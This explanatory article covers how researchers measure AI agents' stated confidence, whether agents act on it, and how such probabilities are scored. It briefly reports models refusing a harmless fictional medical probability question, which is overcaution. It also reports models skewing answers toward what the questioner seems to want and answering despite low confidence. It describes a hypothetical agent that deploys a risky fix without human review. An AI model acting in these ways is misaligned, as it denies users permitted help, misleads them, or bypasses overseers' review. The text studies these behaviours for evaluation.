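# Calibration measures for AI agents, and whether agents act on their stated beliefs

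## Beliefs, actions and outcomes: the three things to compare

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions toward a goal, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders. It will also give a probability, in words or numbers, if asked how likely its next step is to succeed. Researchers call this probability the agent's stated confidence. They study how to obtain it, how accurate it is, and whether the agent's actions are consistent with it.

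Suppose a coding agent has written a fix for a fault in a payment system and puts the probability that the fix works at 0.9. It must either deploy the fix or ask a person to review it first. It deploys the fix, and the payment system goes down. An evaluator cannot tell from the outage alone what went wrong. The agent's estimate may have been far too high, with only six in ten of the fixes it rates at 0.9 actually working. The estimate may have been accurate, but an outage does so much damage that nobody should deploy at 0.9. Or the estimate and the decision may both have been sound, and this was the one fix in ten that fails.

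Calibration is the match between belief and outcome. About 90% of the fixes that the agent gives a 0.9 probability of working should work. Checking this takes many cases, because the result of a single fix can't confirm or refute a probability of 0.9. The Brier score and the expected calibration error are two ways to measure calibration, which does not depend on the cost of an outage.

Belief–action consistency is whether the agent deploys a fix when its own probability, together with the gains and losses, makes deploying the better choice. An evaluator can judge this for a single decision without learning whether the fix worked. Decision quality compares actions with outcomes. It is what the agent's choices gain or lose over many cases, and an evaluator can measure it even if the agent never states a probability.

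People easily confuse the first two, since both sound like asking whether the agent "means" its 0.9. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a decision maker that sincerely holds miscalibrated beliefs from a language model whose stated probabilities have little to do with whatever governs its choices, for instance because later training has distorted how it puts them into words. Their example is a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and these causes need different fixes.

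### When acting is worth it

To say what a probability recommends, one needs the expected value of each option: multiply the value of every possible result by its probability, and add up. Let a working fix be worth 1, let a failed one cost λ (the Greek letter lambda), and let asking a person be worth 0. If the agent's confidence is c, the expected value of deploying is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)c − λ.

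Deploying is at least as good as asking when this is zero or more, which happens when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. When the loss from a failure equals the gain from a success (λ = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It is 0.8 for λ = 4 and 0.9 for λ = 9. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so a gain of 10 and a loss of 40 also give 0.8. At the coding agent's probability of 0.9, deploying is the better choice when λ = 4, with an expected value of +0.5, and breaks even when λ = 9. If the loss from an outage is 99 times the gain from the fix, the threshold is 0.99, and deploying at 0.9 has an expected value of −9.

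Asking usually takes up the person's time and leaves the fault live in the meantime. If we represent this as a penalty k, the threshold falls to (λ − k) / (1 + λ). With λ = 9, a penalty of k = 1 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. An agent that deploys at 0.85 therefore breaks the rule if k = 0 but follows it if k = 1, so an evaluator who has not specified the penalties cannot call the agent inconsistent.

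In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues derive the threshold from the same three payoffs and test whether models decline to answer when their own confidence is below it. The models mostly answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues start from the threshold and derive the penalty. They propose that a test should state a confidence level t, tell the model to answer only above it, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. The penalty is then 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) An ordinary test that counts only correct answers is the case λ = 0. Its threshold is zero, so a guess is always at least as good as "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues list work this way, including SWE-bench, in which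 a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. Tuning a coding agent to do well on such benchmarks therefore never rewards it for stopping to ask.

Using this threshold, we can easily construct agents for which one of the three matches holds and another fails. The table uses λ = 4, so the threshold is 0.8, and there is no penalty for asking.

| Stated confidence | Fixes that work | What the agent does | Calibrated? | Consistent? | Average result per fix |
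|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | Deploys | No | Yes | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 60% | Deploys | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 90% | Deploys | No | No | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 70% | Asks | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The agent in the top row is overconfident and already acts on its stated probabilities, so training it to act on them would change nothing. It needs better probabilities. The agent in the second row loses just as much, but its probabilities are well calibrated and it ignores them. A simple external rule that blocks any deployment when the agent's stated probability is below 0.8 would stop its losses. The same rule would harm the agent in the third row, which is underconfident and gains by deploying even when its stated probability is below 0.8.

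The agent in the bottom row is calibrated and consistent but earns nothing. It gives every fix a confidence of 0.7, 70% of the fixes work, and it asks every time, as it should at that confidence. Suppose half the fixes are easy ones that work 95% of the time and half are hard ones that work 45% of the time. An agent that could tell them apart would deploy the easy ones, gain an average of 0.75 on each, and average 0.375 over the whole set. The agent in the table can't do this because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Conversely, miscalibration can be harmless. An agent that reports 0.99 when the true probability is 0.85 is overconfident by 0.14, but both numbers are above 0.8 and lead to the same action.

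### Belief as what one would bet

The idea that people's probabilities should show in their actions is about a century old. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 of measuring belief "qua basis of action". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes to degree 0.9 that the fix works would regard 90 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does.

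The definition appealed partly because it gives a standard for judging beliefs. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on "the fix works" and another 60 cents for a ticket on "the fix fails" spends $1.20 on a pair that pays exactly one dollar, so they lose 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A person is open to one exactly when their degrees of belief violate the laws of probability.

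Money makes a poor measure, though, because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey's remedy was to derive both probabilities and values from preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C otherwise. Writing u for how much the person values each result, their degree of belief in X must then be

(u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

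If A is asking a person (worth 0), B is a working fix (worth 1) and C is a failed fix (worth −λ), the formula gives λ/(1 + λ). The decision threshold is therefore the degree of belief at which deploying is a fair bet. This suggests that an evaluator could measure an agent's belief without asking for it, by raising λ step by step and noting where the agent switches from deploying to asking. If the agent still deploys at λ = 4 but asks at λ = 9, it is choosing as an agent with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 would choose. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this approach a general basis in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected value under a single set of probabilities.

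The weak point is that a choice depends on both belief and value. An agent that switches to asking at λ = 4 may think the fix has a 0.8 chance of working, or it may think the chance is higher but be strongly averse to outages. Ramsey compared the problem of betting to separating two forces that work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further problems: people may bet against their real opinion to mislead someone, they may enjoy or dislike gambling itself, and placing a bet can change what the bet is about (a large bet on sleeping well tonight can keep the bettor awake). Some philosophers also question whether a being needs preferences to have beliefs.

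Ramsey also explained what makes a degree of belief good, and his account is close to what researchers now call calibration. He wrote that if a person habitually judges yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best degree of belief to have in that judgment is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. He needed this idea as well as the one about betting because betting behaviour only establishes what someone believes, and a person can bet in perfect accord with a ridiculous opinion.

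### What "belief" means for a language model

All of this needs some adjustment for language models. An experimenter can pay a person for an accurate forecast, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can really pay a model, and that it is unclear whether a model would care about money if it had any. A prompt saying that an error loses nine points only gives the model more text. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a pattern of activity inside the model that marks statements as true or false, and they propose four conditions for counting such a pattern as a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, which means that it respects logic and probability and does not change when someone rewords the sentence. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it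 works for statements about cities and statements about numbers. Finally, the model should use it to work out what to write.

They looked inside the models partly because the models of the time offered so little behaviour to study. That reason is weaker now that agents run code and make choices with consequences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) return to behaviour and ask whether a single number per case is enough to predict what a model will do. They used 16 prompts to question each of nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers inferred a degree of belief for each case from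 the answers to one kind of prompt, then used it to predict the answers to the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weaker models were much less predictable.

Here, a model's "belief" means a quantity, inferred from some of the model's behaviour, that predicts the rest of its behaviour. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. For a similar reason, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* to describe what such systems do while leaving open whether they have minds. Under this definition, a model's stated confidence is one piece of evidence about its belief, and possibly a poor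 one.

The belief to compare with an agent's decision is the one that agent held when it decided. Smolin and Wilder had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which stretch of reasoning came before. A coding agent that has spent an hour on a fault may well hold a different belief about its fix than a fresh copy of the same model would.

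It would be strange to demand perfect consistency of such systems, because people are not perfectly consistent either. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) paid students to forecast their opponent's next move in a simple two-choice game and then to make their own. The students picked the move that their forecast recommended almost 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choice. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, Rey-Biel (2009) found that subjects did so 67.2% of the time in games with three options, where random choice would give about a third. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) report that their subjects failed to act on their forecasts in almost half of the games.

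## Obtaining a probability from an agent

To compare an agent's action with its belief, an evaluator needs a probability for the belief. The evaluator can ask the agent for one, read the probabilities the model assigns to words as it writes, run the agent several times and count how often the results agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. These methods often give different probabilities for the same case. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used several of them in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* because they saw no consensus on which is best.

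### Asking for a number or a word

The evaluator adds a line to the prompt, such as "Give the probability from 0 to 100 that your fix works", finds the number in the reply and divides it by 100. This works with any model that returns text. It costs almost nothing when the question is included in the task prompt, but more if the agent investigates before answering. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review finished software patches. Each estimate took about 13 steps and cost $0.23, which rose to about 23 steps and $0.52 when the agent was told to look for bugs first.

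An agent can state a probability in words instead of numbers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) offered models ten ordered categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of 0.1. Because the ranges are fixed, the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the model means by "likely". Such guesses are risky because, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models put probability words in much the same order as people do but don't share people's calibration in using them.

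An evaluator can also let the model answer freely and have a second model turn its hedges into a probability, for example scoring "I am not very sure" as 0.3 (*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, 2026). *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with stated numbers and token probabilities on 80 models answering exam questions, and found that it had the best calibration and discrimination. Some of that advantage has little to do with self-knowledge, because small models often ignored the required format and the judging model scored those replies, many of which happened to be wrong, as very uncertain.

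Models' stated probabilities have known distortions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, reports that models favour high, round numbers, that the wording of the question changes the result, and that answers can shift towards what the questioner seems to want. Models sometimes give no number. When Pal and colleagues asked for the probability that a fictional patient had diabetes, models often refused, probably because of their safety training. There is also evidence that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit more closely than its chance of being right.

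### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write next, and converts these scores into probabilities. When a question has a few fixed answers, the evaluator can read the model's confidence directly from these probabilities. *System1-Arena* (2026) puts one question with lettered options in the prompt, asks for the letter only, and looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the position where the answer starts. For a yes/no question, it counts "Yes" and "yes" as the same answer. Some probability always goes to tokens outside the list, which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls unexpressed mass. If it is large, the model may not be answering the question in the form given.

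An evaluator can estimate how likely a model thinks its solution is to be correct by showing it the task and the solution, asking whether the solution is correct, and reading the probability it assigns to the token "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced this method and called it P(True). P(True) can differ from the model's stated confidence. For example, a model may write "90%" in its reply but assign "True" a probability of 0.6.

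For a free-form answer, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but the product shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Tao and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which is 0.95 here. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is true. Both describe how expected this particular wording was, and a correct answer that the model could phrase in fifty ways may score badly.

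Raw token probabilities are often too extreme, and temperature scaling is the usual repair. It divides every logit z by a constant τ (tau) before the conversion to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a τ below 1 makes them more extreme. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05, τ = 2 lowers the 0.95 to 0.81. The evaluator picks τ using questions with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues chose the value that gave the lowest expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and success rate) on 1,000 questions. They ran their experiments on another 1,000.

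With two options, temperature scaling never changes which of two cases has the higher confidence, so it doesn't affect discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With four options, scaling can change the order of two questions, because confidence in the top option also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided. Kumaran and colleagues nevertheless treat AUROC as unchanged for their four-option questions. A more practical problem for agents is that the evaluator chooses τ to fit particular data, and the situations an agent meets late in a run may differ from those at the start, as Lin and colleagues point out.

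Token probabilities are also not always available. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that the company's API rejects requests for them from most GPT-5 models with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 returned some. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Even when token probabilities are available, they may be of little use for a model that reasons before acting, because the reasoning has usually determined the choice before the model writes its action. After reasoning that ends "so I will deploy", the token "deploy" has a probability near 1 whatever the evidence was. For this reason, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ignored the action token's probability in gpt-oss-20b,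 an open OpenAI model, and counted how often the model chose each action over many runs. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes another problem, which is that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers often makes a model's token probabilities concentrate on a few choices.

### Sampling answers and measuring their spread

In sampling, the evaluator runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. If eight of ten runs name the same cause for a fault, the confidence in that cause is 0.8. This method needs only the agent's text output, but ten runs use ten times as much compute as one.

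Predictive entropy describes the whole spread of the answers. If the possible outputs have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

measured in bits. It is zero when one output is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n are equally likely. (Many papers use the natural logarithm, which multiplies every value by 0.69.)

Suppose the coding agent explains a fault ten times and produces ten different sentences. If each sentence counts as a separate output with probability 0.1, the entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the highest value ten samples can give. But eight of the sentences blame a database timeout in different words, one blames an expired certificate and one blames a full disk. Grouped by meaning, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is

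−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.26 + 0.66 = 0.92 bits.

This second figure is the semantic entropy, −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m), where the sum is over the meanings m and P(m) is the total probability of all outputs with that meaning. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) popularized the method. A language model groups two answers together if each implies the other. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, because a meaning with a true probability of 5% will be missing from them about 60% of the time.

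Grouping actions is harder than grouping sentences. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to an outside service may return different results if something has changed in between. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tried two workarounds on agents that use tools. One compares which tools each run used, and the other has a judging model read two complete runs and decide whether they reached the same outcome. On tasks where they could check the judge against the final state of a database, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

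Runs can agree with each other and still fail. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telephone-company support tasks in that study, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. On those tasks, the AUROC of judged agreement was 0.34, which means that runs with more agreement were less likely to have succeeded. Some of the measured spread also came from differences in the simulated customer between runs.

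### Training a probe

A probe reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The evaluator runs the model on many questions with known answers, saves the activations h at a chosen layer and position, and marks each answer right or wrong. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b such that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

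predicts those marks as well as possible. On a new question, p is the confidence. It costs almost nothing to compute, but the evaluator needs labelled training data and access to the inside of the model, which commercial providers rarely give to outsiders.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 10,000 trivia questions. Each probe read the model's activations at the last token before the answer. On four sets of factual questions, three of them new to the probes, the probes' calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B on a set of questions about named entities, the probe had a calibration error of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.529 and 0.81 for stated confidence.

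The probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer. When it ranked right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. The probe could still rank answers on mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. It is unknown whether probes trained on quiz questions can judge an agent's actions on a long task. Lin and colleagues searched for a study of this and found none.

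Xi and colleagues also replaced the confidence figures in the model's own sample answers with the probe's scores and trained the model on the result. This reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence on unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113. Once the model was trained, anyone could get the improved confidence figures by asking it, without the access that the probe requires. The method only helps an evaluator who can retrain the model.

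### Which signal to trust

In August 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan published the comparison closest to an agent setting. They ran five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on four sets of multi-step tasks with tools and tested how well each signal separated successful runs from failed ones.

| Signal | Extra work per task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.63 |
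| Stated confidence or P(True) | One call | 0.69 |
| Agreement on the actions taken | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement of the final messages | Three more runs, six small comparisons | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the outcome, by a judging model | Three more runs, three calls to the judge | 0.69 |

Each AUROC is an average over models and task sets, using whichever variant of the signal did best in each case. This inflates the results for signals with many variants. Token probabilities had by far the most variants but still ranked near the bottom. Their results also varied widely depending on how the evaluator combined the probabilities from many steps into one score. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone-company tasks, averaging one token-probability score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using the first step alone gave 0.23. The differences among the better signals are small compared with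 the statistical error, so a single self-assessment call seems the sensible default, with repeated runs reserved for cases where a failure would be serious.

Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers may work better than using either alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of exam and mathematics questions. In mathematics, stated confidence from a single run had an AUROC of 0.71. Averaging it over eight runs raised this to 0.81, and agreement among eight runs gave 0.79. A plain average of agreement and stated confidence reached 0.84 with only two runs. This average also did best in the sciences and humanities, but by a smaller margin. None of these were agent tasks, so the result only suggests that the method is worth trying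 on agents.

### When to ask, and about what

Asking an agent for a probability before it acts may change the action, because the number becomes part of the text the model uses to decide what to do next. For example, when Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers, requiring the models to state their confidence made most of them better at defending the answers they were sure of and giving up the others. A test that asks first may therefore overstate how consistently the agent acts on its beliefs when nobody asks. Asking afterwards doesn't affect the action, but the agent's answer may be influenced by a need to justify its choice or by new information about the outcome.

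Asking in a fresh context avoids both problems, but the fresh copy hasn't done the agent's reasoning, so it may not share the agent's belief, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggest. The cleanest solution is to copy the agent's whole context at the moment of decision, question the copy, and let the original continue. This requires access to everything the agent has written, including reasoning that some providers hide. Kumaran and colleagues, who studied when models decline to answer, took a simpler precaution. They measured confidence in a first round where the models could not decline, so that the choice of whether to decline could not affect the measurement.

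The question must also specify which event the probability is for. "How confident are you?" could refer to the answer, the next step or the whole task, and these can have very different probabilities. If a task needs twenty steps to go right and each has a 0.95 chance, the chance that all twenty do is anywhere from 0 to 0.95, depending on how often the failures occur in the same runs. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that an agent can be overconfident about whether a tool call is needed and underconfident about whether its final answer is right, or the reverse.

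Small differences in wording can reverse the meaning of a number. Bouchard and Chauhan ask the model to guess whether the run succeeded and to give the probability that this guess is correct. A reply of "No, 0.9" then means a 0.1 chance of success.

Asking the question several times and averaging the agent's stated confidence evens out some of the randomness, if the agent reasons afresh each time. Repeated answers that follow the same reasoning mostly measure that one line of thought. Del and colleagues found that averaging over five full runs brought nearly all of the available gain outside mathematics, and that going from five to eight runs added less than half a percentage point of AUROC.

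### Uncertainty about the action and uncertainty about the world

Entropy can describe an agent's choice of action as well as its answers, but the entropy of its actions can differ from its uncertainty about the situation. Suppose the coding agent knows that a fault comes from a missing setting. It can add the setting in either of two files, which would work equally well, and it picks each half the time. Its action entropy is 1 bit, though it has no doubt about the cause. Now suppose the fault has two equally likely causes, and undoing yesterday's update would fix both. The agent undoes the update every time, so its action entropy is zero, though its uncertainty about the cause is 1 bit.

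How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the agent would do with the answer. Let q(s) be the agent's probability for each state of the world s, and V(s, a) the value of action a in that state. The expected value of perfect information is

I = Σₛ q(s) maxₐ V(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ q(s) V(s, a),

which is the average result if the agent could learn the state before choosing, minus the best it can expect without learning it. When undoing the update cures both causes, I is zero. If each cause needed its own repair, worth 1 when it matches and 0 when it doesn't, the agent would expect 1 with the information and 0.5 without it, so I would be 0.5. The entropy of its belief is 1 bit in both cases.

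Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured a model's uncertainty about its next action separately from its uncertainty about its current state. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, drawn in text, to collect a key and open a door. At many points in its reasoning, they made it choose a direction immediately and read the token probabilities. The probability of the direction it finally took averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. But the beliefs about position and progress that probes decoded from its activations became less certain, with average entropy rising from 1.49 before the reasoning to 2.09 after it.

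The activations just before the move may hold less information about the model's position and more about the move. This does not necessarily mean the model had become less sure where it was, since the whole maze was in the prompt throughout. When the researchers asked the model direct questions about the maze, the entropy of its answers fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.34 bits, around the point where it settled on a direction. The two measures of belief therefore moved in opposite directions, though not over exactly the same stretch of reasoning.

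*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measures an agent's "belief entropy" by asking the agent how far the task has progressed and what is still unknown, then computing the entropy of the response. A weakness of asking about the world in this way is that the entropy reflects both doubt about the task and the many ways of phrasing a reply. Comparing the entropy at two moments is therefore sound only if the contribution from phrasing stays about the same. Offering a fixed list of answers removes most of the variation in phrasing, but the evaluator must then know in advance which states of the world are possible.

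## Scoring the probabilities

An evaluator who knows the outcomes can score an agent's probabilities in several ways, and an agent can do well on one score and badly on another. To compare the scores, suppose the coding agent attempts ten fixes. It gives five of them a 0.9 probability of working, and three of those work. It gives the other five a 0.3 probability, and one of those works. Four of the ten fixes work, so the overall success rate, or base rate, is 0.4.

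### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

At 0.9, a fix that works adds 0.01 to the sum and one that fails adds 0.81. At 0.3, a success adds 0.49 and a failure 0.09. The agent's score is therefore

(3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.25.

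A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. An agent that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so this agent, which also scored 0.25, has done no better.

The score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Under older marking schemes, forecasters could improve their marks by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a formula that gives them no reason to do this. Suppose the agent believes that a fix has probability q of working but reports p. The score it should expect is

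q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. Only reporting the true belief therefore minimizes the expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. With a belief of 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.33.

Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, an agent that believed an event had a probability of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1. Training on that score would teach the agent to claim certainty. A proper score is useful to the evaluator even when the model isn't trying to improve its score, because no set of reports can have a better expected score than the true probabilities.

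Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice those above and the worst possible score is 2. Some authors still use this version. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) keeps the doubling and also reverses the sign, so higher scores are better.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A score of 0.25 doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or unable to tell good fixes from bad ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two. Group the tasks by the probability the agent gave. Let nₖ be the number of tasks with probability Pₖ, sₖ the success rate among them, and s the overall success rate. Then

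B = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − sₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − s)² + s(1 − s).

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration despite its name, so lower is better. Here it is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.05. The second term, resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall rate. It is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04, and it is subtracted from the score, so higher is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the agent succeeds, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The score is therefore 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25.

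Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains these terms more simply, as differences between scores. Replacing each of the agent's probabilities with the success rate that goes with it, so that 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.3 becomes 0.2, lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20. Reliability is this 0.05 difference, which measures how much miscalibration worsens the agent's score. Replacing all ten probabilities with the overall success rate, 0.4, gives a score of 0.24. Resolution is the 0.04 difference between that score and the recalibrated forecasts' 0.20. The same subtractions work for any score.

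Recalibrating an agent's probabilities can remove the reliability term but cannot add resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates this with a forecaster who gives 0.5 to every case, when half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while a forecaster who gave each case its true probability would score 0.09. Recalibration cannot close that gap, because the first forecaster gives both kinds of case the same probability.

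The terms are therefore worth looking at separately. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several ways of deciding which of a model's answers to accept without human review. The confidence score head had a Brier score of 0.16, no better than a constant forecast. It had the highest resolution of any method, 0.064, but its reliability term of 0.07 cancelled this out. Having a language model judge the answers gave the lowest calibration error but less than half the resolution of the confidence score head. An evaluator with enough labelled data to recalibrate would do better to start with the confidence score head.

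### The other scores

The log score is −ln p when the fix works and −ln(1 − p) when it fails, averaged over the tasks. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a failure is 2.3 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at p = 0.99 and infinite at p = 1, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The coding agent's log score is 0.76.

Two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Suppose 90% of fixes work, and one agent gives every fix a 0.99 probability of working while another gives every fix 0.8. The first agent has a slightly better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.100, but a clearly worse log score, 0.47 against 0.36. The log score is the better guide if a failure after a stated probability of 0.99 is much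 worse than one after 0.9, though measures that focus on high-confidence predictions give more detail.

The log score is awkward to use because models often claim certainty. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those, so its log score is infinite. An evaluator can cap probabilities, but the penalty for each of these errors then depends on the cap. It is 4.6 with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999.

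The Brier skill score compares the agent with a constant forecast of the base rate:

skill = 1 − B / (s(1 − s)).

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, zero for forecasts that do as well as always predicting the base rate, and negative for worse ones. For the coding agent it is 1 − 0.25/0.24 = −0.04. The base rate is often too easy to beat, so Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best readily available fallback, which for a coding agent might be the success rate for tasks of the same type.

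The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the forecasts into groups, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |confidence_b − success rate_b|.

In the example, the weighted average of the gaps is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. Some benchmarks use the root mean square of the gaps instead, which is √0.05 ≈ 0.22 here.

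AUROC measures discrimination. With four successes and six failures, there are 24 ways to pair a success with a failure. The success had the higher probability in 12 pairs, the failure did in 2, and the two were equal in the other 10. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71. How ties are counted matters a lot when an agent uses few distinct values. Here, counting them as losses would give 0.50, and counting them as wins 0.92.

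The table adds two other sets of forecasts for the same ten fixes: the recalibrated ones, and a constant forecast of 0.4.

| Measure | Question it answers | Agent (0.9 and 0.3) | Recalibrated (0.6 and 0.2) | Always 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | How far are the probabilities from the outcomes? | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Log score | The same, with heavy penalties for confident errors | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
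| Brier skill score | Are they better than stating the base rate? | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0 |
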